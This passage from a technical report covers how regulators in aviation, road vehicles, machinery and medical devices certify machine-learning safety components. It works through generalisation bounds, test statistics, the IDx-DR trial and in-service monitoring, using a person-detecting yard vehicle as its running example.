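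EASA initially limits which machine learning components it will accept. A component trained on labelled examples may contain items at design assurance level C or D, but not A or B. If the training uses unlabelled data, only level D is allowed. EASA will not accept components that keep learning in service. Engineers also may not give an item a lower level than the component that contains it, although aviation practice otherwise allows this where independent items back each other up.

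A separate scale describes how much authority the system has. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees and can override them, and Level 3 systems have full authority. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

The concept paper lists objectives but mostly leaves the methods to the applicant. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of this gap in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* with a step-by-step method for defining the operating conditions. Defining them takes care because EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the narrower *operational design domain* of the ML component. The operational design domain includes properties of the input, such as blur from a vibrating camera. If an image falls outside this domain, the rest of the system has to keep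 the aircraft safe.

### Metrics, test data and robustness

EASA lets applicants choose their own metrics, but engineers must be able to use them in the safety assessment. Where that assessment is quantitative, the metrics must give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. For the runway network, these failures might be failing to detect a runway and reporting one in the wrong place.

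In its concept paper, EASA suggests a way to relate a model's error metrics to safety requirements. Engineers measure the error, add a margin for new data, and calculate how later processing changes the failure probability. They also look for conditions in which errors are concentrated, and either restrict the system's use in those conditions or add another safeguard. For example, a program that compares successive images can filter out an isolated error, but not one that recurs in every image of an approach. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

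Developers need separate data sets for training, for comparing candidate models and for the final test. EASA prefers real data for the test, with synthetic data for cases such as flight at the aircraft's limits. It also warns that developers who change the model after a poor test result may need a new test set.

Two of the conditions on test data are too weak to support a statistical claim. The first requires that the test set share no data point with the other data sets, but near-identical images from one video can be split between the sets without violating it. Under the second, EASA may tolerate some shared data for less critical applications. A test on shared examples partly measures memorization, so developers should exclude those examples when they calculate the error.

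For robustness, EASA asks for three kinds of evidence:

- Developers examine whether small changes in training, such as replaced examples or different random starting weights, lead to a very different network.
- They check that small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, do not upset the finished network anywhere in its operational design domain.
- They test it in adverse conditions such as fog and snow, on inputs from outside the domain, and on inputs that somebody has designed to fool it.

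Mathematical proof would be stronger than testing, but EASA notes that current methods seem to work only in the neighbourhood of individual inputs.

### How to bound the error on new data

A network usually makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones. Objective LM-04 of the concept paper is therefore to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A *generalisation bound* states that the gap between the error measured in development and the error in operation is smaller than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random sample of data that the developers collected, so 1 − δ is a confidence level.

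The simplest bound comes from testing. The developers freeze the network and run it on n independent examples that it has never seen. Hoeffding's inequality, solved for the margin instead of the number of samples, then gives

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.9957 / 20,000) = 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. A network with a measured error of 2% therefore has a true error below about 3.2%. A two-sided limit would be 1.4 points. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the result is the same for networks of any size.

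If the 10,000 images come from only 100 landings, however, n is closer to 100, and the bound grows to 12 points.

As in Levy and Perl's proposal, the inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when errors are rare. With 200 errors in 10,000 examples, it puts the true error below 3.2%, while the exact binomial method puts it below about 2.25%. With no errors, the bounds are 1.2% and 0.03% respectively.

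Another family of bounds needs no test data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 how to bound the error from the training results and the capacity of the type of model. They measured capacity by what is now called the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that such a model could sort into two classes in every possible way. EASA gives this version of the bound, where d is the VC dimension and n is now the number of training examples:

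ε = √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

A very small model with a VC dimension d of 10 and 10,000 training examples has a bound of 8.9 points. If d is a million, the developers need about 80 billion training examples to reach the 1.2 points they would get from 10,000 test examples. With fewer training examples than d, the model may be able to fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect training score is then no evidence about new images, and the theory gives no useful bound. Large networks often have fewer training examples than d, because the VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights.

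The two methods differ so much because a capacity bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced, while a test bound has to hold only for the one the developers froze. The yard's developers faced the same problem when they tested ten versions of the detector, but here there are vastly more than ten possible versions.

The applicant uses the chosen bound as a margin in the safety assessment. If the assessment allows an error of 5% and the bound is 1.2 percentage points, the measured error must not exceed 3.8%. EASA points out that such errors are averages, so a runway-detection network could stay below 5% overall and still fail on most approaches into low sun. Under objective LM-14, EASA also wants applicants to confirm the bound on the test data. This is a useful check on a bound derived from training, but it is circular if the bound was calculated from the same test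 data.

### The Daedalean studies and MLEAP

Much of this guidance goes back to two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, the projects covered systems that guide a landing by camera and systems that spot other aircraft. The first project's report, CoDANN (2020), reviewed generalisation bounds. EASA's concept paper repeats its finding that bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA therefore offers test-based bounds as the alternative for now, but notes the drawback that they need a large additional test set.

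The first study also proposed checking whether data belong to the intended domain by using a separate program to estimate how likely a data set is to come from it. Developers confirm that the program gives high values for data from inside the domain and low values for data from outside, which they can do without labelling any data. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*, the report on the traffic detector, further discusses unfamiliar inputs and also covers the network's assurance level, its uncertainty estimates and the conventional tracking software around it. These topics all relate to how the rest of the system copes with an imperfect network, which matters more when nobody can derive a tight bound from training.

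Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, updated CoDANN's classification of methods for obtaining the bounds and warned that developers often misunderstand these methods. Some methods estimate a network's capacity from the size of its weights instead of their number. The team reports that some of these measures correlate negatively with performance on new data, so an applicant who used one to choose between two networks could easily pick the worse one.

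On this evidence, an applicant with a large network should base the LM-04 bound on independent test data. This satisfies the objective without new theory, though the applicant still has to consider how many test examples there are and whether they resemble operating conditions.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

None of EASA's material on learning assurance was binding in early December 2026. The agency published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA presents them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the rules apply to Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal will adapt the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. In September,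 Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, including operations with no person present. EASA still listed it as a proposal on 5 December.

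A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is drafting the detailed standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. The committee intends it to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE and EUROCAE to the FAA, the first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. It allows airborne components up to level C. For air traffic management, the draft includes the second-highest software level, which EASA's concept paper rules out for now.

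The committee has repeatedly missed its dates. A first ballot in spring 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in early December 2026, with a target date of 31 December. According to the page, the accompanying examples of how applicants would use the standard are not expected until mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried in 2025 about whether the standard would be ready in time for the agency's rules.

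### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

When existing guidance does not fit a new technology, the FAA uses *issue papers* to record how a particular applicant will show that a product meets the regulations. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA recommends starting with functions that can do little harm and with models that no longer change.

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, proposed such a function, called Recommended Cruise Level. It suggests the best altitude to the pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function so that they could work out what evidence to require without putting a flight at risk.

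Collins first submitted a description of the network, its intended use and its operating conditions. It also described how it had collected the data and trained the network, and reported test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper that records it. The method applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network was not held to looser requirements for being only one part of a larger piece of software.

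The adviser is an easier case than a runway or person detector, partly because a pilot checks its advice and partly because the original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any flight, so Collins could produce as many labelled test cases as it wanted. EASA makes an exception for such substitutes and allows a test set that comes entirely from an accurate model. Werner and colleagues describe another substitute, a network that compresses the large tables of a collision-avoidance system. The network alone loses some information, but a hybrid design keeps the stored answers correct. Engineers can compare the network with the original tables and need no statistical bound for the entries they have checked. They can't do the same for a person detector, because no table lists every possible image of a person in a yard.

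### Six characteristics of a trained model

The FAA has also told manufacturers which characteristics of a trained model will probably need requirements and evidence. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples apply them to the yard.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the development data | Overlap between the detector's boxes and the annotators' boxes |
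| Behaviour | The output inside the operational domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the detector reports in rain, and in snow if the domain excludes snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Missed people per encounter |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 95% attached to the bound on missed people |
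| Sensitivity | The change in the output when the input changes slightly | Whether a box disappears when the image is a little darker |
| Data completeness | How well the development data cover the valid inputs | Whether there are images of people crouching at night |

Expected error and level of confidence together come close to what the yard's developers have to prove, which is a failure probability with a confidence level. However, the definition of "level of confidence" is vague and could equally refer to the model's own confidence score. "Precision" also has a different meaning here than in object detection. Because the FAA calls every output inside the domain intended behaviour, failing to detect a person at dusk would be an error within intended behaviour. Applicants should define these terms in their own documents before they assign numbers to them.

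### Evidence about the process or about the model

The FAA objects that ED-324/ARP6983 focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the resulting model. This reverses the agency's usual position on complex software, for which it accepts development assurance.

A network warrants different treatment because a careful process reveals less about it. A reviewer can confirm that the team specified its data, reviewed its labels and documented its training, and still not know what the network has learned. Cheng and colleagues' highway networks, for instance, behaved very differently after training on the same data. There is also no operating record showing that components developed under learning assurance fail less often. Testing the frozen network measures its errors directly, regardless of how it was developed.

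SAE International and EUROCAE defended the process in their presentation to the FAA. The draft requires more work where a failure would do more harm, starts from requirements for performance and data quality, and keeps existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. The limits to level C and to offline learning guard against surprises from a new technology. The committee calls its approach performance-based, but adds that a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This does not suit a component with an error rate, because a detector that misses 1 person in 20,000 is not correct but still meets the yard's target.

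A better argument for process evidence is that test results depend on facts nobody can learn from the finished model, such as whether the test data were new, how many earlier versions failed the same test, and who checked the labels. Records of the development process may show these facts.

For functions at level C or D, the FAA is right to put measured performance ahead of process evidence. The limit for a "major" failure, which corresponds to level C, is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months on a hundred simulators running in real time, if the simulation is realistic. The measurement can then be the main evidence for the safety claim, and process records can support its assumptions. No feasible test can demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ rate required at level A, so a claim at that level would have to rest mostly on the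 process, and nobody has shown that learning assurance is strong enough for that. EASA and the joint committee both exclude level A, whatever they think of the FAA's objection.

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that because the two agencies disagree, a manufacturer may have to produce two sets of evidence for the same component, and that the cost could keep some useful functions off the market. They advise developers to prepare for whichever agency's requirement is stricter, and want the agencies to run joint pilot projects.

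### What the authorities have approved

The clearest approval so far is the issue paper for the Collins adviser, which approves a method of showing compliance but not the adviser's installation in an aircraft. In Europe, EASA wrote in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects, through special conditions for individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but none seems to have been publicly announced. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. In September, EASA (2026) gave regulators from Asia and the Pacific a summary of its AI work, which listed guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved product.

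The systems closest to use mostly give advice. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its AI conference in September 2026. One helps pilots compare their options, another analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification paperwork. The manufacturer of the pilot aid emphasises that the pilot makes the decisions. The yard vehicle, by contrast, brakes on its own with no driver supervising it. On EASA's scale it would be a Level 3 system, which only the unfinished Proposed Issue 03 covers.

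## Certification of road vehicles, machinery and medical devices

Outside aviation, the rules on who must see which statistical evidence before release vary by sector. In the United States, the developer of an automatic eye-screening system had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a clinical trial with limits fixed in advance, and anyone can read the results. In Europe, the maker of a machine like the yard vehicle will soon have to show its evidence to an independent assessor, but can keep it from everyone else. Approval of a self-driving car is based mainly on a safety case and an audit of the company, and the UN rules do not specify an acceptable failure probability.

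### Four standards for road vehicles

Car engineers use different standards for different causes of harm. None of them applies to the yard vehicle, but its hazards show how the standards divide the work:

| Standard | What it covers | Example from the yard | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | The camera freezes and keeps sending an old image | For hardware failures, none for software errors |
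| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction, caused by limited performance, gaps in the specification or foreseeable misuse | Everything works as designed, but the detector misses a crouching person | The manufacturer sets its own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements, building on the two standards above | The training images include too few crouching people | The manufacturer sets its own |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole vehicle without a human driver | Nobody has explained why stopping is always a safe fallback | The manufacturer sets its own |

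Although ASILs have no failure rates attached, ISO 26262 offers limits for random hardware failures, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, the strictest grade. It also lets manufacturers rely on the service record of a component that is already on the road. At ASIL D, this requires 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, which supports a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at a confidence level of only 70%. The failure-free formula gives the same number, since ln(1/0.3) is 1.2. A 95% confidence level would require 3 billion hours. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would collect 1.2 billion hours in three years, but the component has to stay essentially unchanged during that time, and few developers go that long without modifying a neural network.

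ISO 21448 is the standard that fits a missed person best. It requires manufacturers to define how much remaining risk they accept and how much testing will show that they have met that limit. One method works backwards from the harm. For the yard, it looks like this:

acceptable miss rate = acceptable injury rate / (chance of a collision after a miss × chance of serious injury in a collision)

Suppose the owner accepts one serious injury in 10 million encounters, or about one every 27 years for the fleet of fifty vehicles. If 1 in 100 missed people fails to step aside, and the low speed and the bumper prevent serious injury in 9 of 10 collisions, the acceptable miss rate is 10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.1), or 1 in 10,000. But if 1 in 50 fails to step aside, perhaps because people have learned to trust the vehicle, the limit drops to 1 in 20,000 and the test has to be twice as long. The estimates of how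 often people fail to step aside and how often collisions cause serious injury are usually harder to defend than the statistics of the test.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the steps for an AI element from its safety requirements, through its data, to the assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but contains no pass mark. A company could follow all four standards and still choose a target that is too lenient.

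### What the UN rules require

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and they must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. After release, they must monitor and report on its performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

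The manufacturer combines evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads in a safety case, according to *ADS* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal. A meeting report on the same site records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley also notes, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the drafts do not prescribe a single performance metric.

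The regulators had good reason to avoid a single test, since no company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before its first sale and the required behaviour varies from a motorway to a school street. But "a competent human driver" is hard to quantify. The average crash rate is too lenient because it includes drunk and tired drivers, and there is no agreed rate for competent drivers alone. Two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with very different targets and confidence levels. The trade magazine Autohaus calls the demands on driving skill modest. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomes the rules as a beginning, but not as a definitive validation of the technology.

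The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, leave the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer but give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication. To show this at 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Manufacturers can therefore use the figure to guide the design and the safety case, but they cannot confirm it by driving before release.

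Much of what an outside assessor sees is about the company rather than the car. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* describes a March 2026 audit under the EU rules, in which TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, examined how Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, manages safety. Such an audit can show that a company is likely to notice a dangerous weakness and act on it, but it does not measure how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

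In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so federal authorities may not see a manufacturer's statistical evidence before the first sale. The UN rules change this only if the government writes them into law.

### Independent assessment of machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. The makers of most machines assess their own products, declare that they meet the law and attach the CE mark. Where machine learning performs a safety function, the maker will need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, quotes the head of a manufacturer as saying that such machinery "can no longer be self-declared".

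The legal text is less clear, because it covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The yard detector learned its behaviour from examples but does not evolve after its developers freeze it, so a manufacturer might argue that it is exempt. That would be a poor reading of the law's purpose, because a frozen network can also miss people.

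The Regulation also sets no acceptable miss rate. Machinery standards do contain failure rates, but they were written for conventional devices. For driverless industrial trucks, the function that detects people normally has to reach performance level d, which corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A safety laser scanner can meet this because it only has to detect that something is within a set distance, and because the rate describes faults in the device. If misses counted as failures, the yard detector's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would be at least a hundred times too high. Its maker would have to keep a scanner as a second safeguard or persuade the assessor to accept a different measure.

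### The Oxa certificate

In December 2026, TÜV SÜD's certification of a driverless tractor under the new Regulation became public. The tractor moves trailers around ports and logistics yards, nearly the same job as the yard vehicle's. Its driving system comes from Oxa, a British developer of self-driving software. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that Oxa takes legal responsibility as manufacturer of the complete vehicle, not just the software. According to Browning, the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity.

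Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, calls the certificate a world first. TÜV SÜD makes the narrower claim that it had not previously certified a machine in which AI performs safety functions. It had already assessed the safety concept of one driverless tractor under the old directive, and EVMagz reports that it had certified another, from Embotech.

None of the published accounts gives a miss rate, a number of test encounters or a confidence level, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing supports the certificate. The accounts also do not explain how Oxa and TÜV SÜD defined a failure, or whether a conventional sensor backs up the AI. TÜV SÜD may well have examined all of this, since a notified body sees technical documents that the public does not.

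Business Quarter notes that operators remain responsible for assessing the risks at their own sites. An owner who bought such a tractor would therefore have to judge whether it misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 in their own yard. The certificate alone is not enough to judge this, so the owner should make the test results, including the operational profile of the test, a condition of purchase. The first tractors are going to a port in Dubai, where heat, dust and glare may differ a good deal from the test conditions.

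### Missing standards and postponed duties

Assessors can apply few standards to a neural network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults, but advises against this use at SIL 2 and above. It contains no method for assessing a model trained to detect people.

ISO and IEC started to fill the gap with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies an AI component by its role and by how well existing safety standards fit it. Engineers can apply those standards in full to some components and supplement them with extra evidence and safeguards for others, but no adequate method exists for the rest. The yard detector has the most critical role, since its output directly determines whether the vehicle brakes, and it probably belongs in the middle group. A technical report contains advice but no requirements, so nobody can certify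 a product against it. The planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements, guidance and worked examples.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act obliges the maker of a high-risk AI system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This would give a buyer an accuracy figure that the Machinery Regulation does not require, although the Act sets no minimum accuracy or confidence level.

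The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under sector laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The amendment also moved machinery to the section of the Act that already contained cars and aircraft, where the technical duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly. The European Commission must write those duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards for the AI Act (commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

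In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, with no record to show why. They argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee, and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the Act's duties for AI.

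The second claim is slightly overstated, because the Regulation already requires machinery with self-evolving behaviour to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year, although for the authorities and not for workers. But the unions are right that, from January 2027 until the new duties apply, people who work beside the machine will have no right to any accuracy figures, even though a notified body may see detailed test results.

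### The trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary medical practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines, without a doctor reading the images, whether the patient has more than a mild form and should see a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR, the first for an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

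The trial measured *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. Sensitivity is what developers of detectors call recall. The developers discussed the limits with the FDA and fixed them before the trial:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
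| Performance goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Patients planned | 149 with the disease | 682 without it |
| Patients analysed | 198 with the disease | 621 without it |
| Correct results | 173 | 556 |
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The estimates differ slightly from the simple fractions (87.4% and 89.5%) because the team applied statistical adjustments that it had also specified in advance. To succeed, the system had to beat both values in the top row, each at a one-sided confidence level of 97.5%. With the planned sample sizes, it had at least an 85% chance of doing so on each measure if its true performance equalled the goals.

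Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goal of 85% sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but the lower end of its confidence interval is 81.8%, so the trial shows with confidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87.4%, a trial would need about 1,900 patients with the disease to have the same 85% chance of confirming that it exceeds 85%. The result for specificity is clearer because its whole interval lies above the goal.

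The trial met many of the conditions required for the yard's test. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, so independence mattered. An outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end. The experts who graded the reference images did not know the software's answers, and nobody analysed the data early. Each patient counted once, however many photographs the staff took.

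The sample over-represented patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Partway through the trial, the organisers began to seek out such patients, as the protocol allowed, to find enough people with the disease. About 32% of these extra patients had it, compared with 19% of the others. The team adjusted its estimate of specificity for this change, but not its estimate of sensitivity. If poor control leads to more severe damage that is easier to see, the system's sensitivity in ordinary patients is lower than the trial's estimate. The team found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, but the system missed only 25 patients with the disease, which is a small number for detecting such an effect.

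Missing data also weaken the result. Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues report that if the software was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would be 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, and conclude that this still rules out 75%. That interval is too narrow. With 173 correct results, a sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 214 patients with the disease, and the exact interval for those numbers is about 74.9% to 85.8%. This worst case is unlikely, but it would put the lower bound at about 75%.

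The software reported that the images of another 33 participants were too poor to judge, and ten of these participants had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%, but the system gave a warning in each case, and staff can refer such patients to a specialist. The yard's monitor works in the same way when it stops the vehicle.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Sensitivity was ten percentage points lower in the trial, which compared the software's results with better reference images and used photographs taken by staff with four hours of training. A yard detector trained and tested only on carefully collected images could lose as much sensitivity.

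The FDA's rule for this type of software now requires a confidence interval for every performance metric. It also requires developers to justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. Later applicants have published similar figures. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, a summary of the FDA file on a rival system, reports 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity in a study of 531 people, compared with goals of more than 82% and 87%.

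The developer tested a later version of IDx-DR on stored data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7%, with an interval of 82.2% to 92.0%. Reusing the test set makes the versions easy to compare, but it provides weaker evidence than a new trial. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance.

### Why a trial cannot settle one in a million

When sensitivity is near 90%, misses are frequent enough for a trial to measure their rate. The 25 misses among 198 patients give an estimated miss rate of about 13%, with an upper limit of 18%, roughly 1.4 times the estimate. For a system that misses one patient in a million, a trial would need about 25 million patients with the disease to produce as many misses and the same relative precision.

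Showing only that the miss rate is below one in a million takes fewer patients, but still requires about 3 million with the disease and no misses. About 24% of the trial's participants had the disease, so the organisers would have to enrol 12.5 million people. The trial enrolled 900 people in seven months, and at that pace this would take about 8,000 years.

The reference diagnosis would become too unreliable long before that. A second kind of scan found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the experts who read the photographs had identified only 6 of them. If experts can miss 13 cases among 819 patients, a trial cannot show whether software errs once in a million, because most of the apparent errors would be mistakes in the reference.

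A miss rate of 13% can be acceptable in this screening because the alternative is worse. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes attend their recommended eye examinations. The disease also develops slowly, so next year's screening may catch a patient whom the software missed, whereas a yard vehicle has only about two seconds to detect a person in front of it.

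## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The claim that the yard detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 applies to one version of the detector under the conditions of its test. It can become false even if nobody changes the vehicle, because a new customer may bring trailers that hide people better, or the yard may move more of its work to the night, when the detector misses more people. Staff may also loosen the safeguards, for instance by making the monitor less sensitive because it stops the vehicle too often. Retraining replaces the version of the detector that the developers tested.

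*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that assessing a new system in the old environment is mathematically the same problem as assessing an old system in a new environment. Its example of the second case is the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch.

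An assurance case written before release cannot account for such changes. A *dynamic assurance case* links its claims to measurements from operation, so engineers can see when a claim no longer holds. Asaadi and colleagues recommend using a computed measure during a mission and revising the written argument only between missions, because the argument's main purpose is to convince people.

### Counting errors in shadow mode

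In *shadow mode*, a component processes live data but controls nothing. The yard's developers could run a retrained detector on every vehicle while the approved one still operates the brakes. If the new detector misses someone, the miss causes no harm and the developers can count it. The fleet of fifty would record about 30,000 encounters with people in a month.

Somebody still has to establish whether a person was there. Later images help, because a person who is clearly visible at 3 m was usually in view a few seconds earlier. Software can trace that person back through the earlier images and check when the detector first reported them. Comparing the two detectors is easy, but it doesn't reveal a person whom both miss. The yard therefore also needs a laser scanner to register encounters independently, and people to review the recordings. Reviewing the fleet's 1,000 daily encounters at 20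 seconds each would take one person about five and a half hours.

Shadow mode also leaves the outcome of some encounters unknown. Once the approved detector brakes, the camera records the view from a slowing vehicle. If the new detector has not reported the person by then, the recording cannot show whether it would have done so in time at full speed. The developers should count these encounters as misses unless a simulation of the remaining approach at full speed shows that it would have.

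### CUBICS and separate estimates for each situation

A single miss rate for all shadow encounters can hide a dangerous condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation. It uses *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

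disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three always add up to 1. Without any data, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. To get a single expected success rate, the method normally adds half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives the same result as a uniform prior.

CUBICS has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the operational domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. Two values for each of these three give eight situations.
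2. For each situation, they form an opinion on whether the component works correctly there. They also form opinions on how often each condition occurs.
3. Each new observation updates the situation in which it occurred. If the vehicle is only 80% sure that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.
4. The method weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs and combines them into an overall figure.

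Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with eight known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates, and those for rare situations stayed more uncertain. They then tested an object detector on 10,000 annotated street images and counted every person in them as one trial:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
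| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show how poor the result is in fog. Herd and colleagues class fog among the situations where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. This is a mistake, because 25% is not adequate. If the 22 people were independent cases, a detector that finds 65% of people would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding so few of them. The engineers should keep such a detector out of fog while they collect more data.

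The method depends on assigning each observation to the right situation. Herd and colleagues' formulas suggest that errors in this step can produce overconfident estimates, although they conclude that such errors only blur the differences between situations. If the vehicle misclassifies 1% of clear-day cases as foggy dawn, the expected share found in fog rises from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

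The starting values also matter when a target is as strict as the yard's. They amount to one imaginary success and one imaginary miss in each situation. If 29,956 encounters without a miss were spread evenly over eight situations, the eight imaginary misses alone would put the expected miss rate at 2.7 in 10,000, nearly three times the owner's limit. Engineers would have to choose starting values suited to rare failures and justify them.

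Herd and colleagues name further limits. The number of situations multiplies with every added condition, the overall figure leaves out situations nobody has thought of, and old observations keep their full weight even if the detector's performance has since changed. Their experiment also used stored images with known answers, so it did not test how well engineers can establish the right answer in the field.

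### Updating confidence in the safety argument

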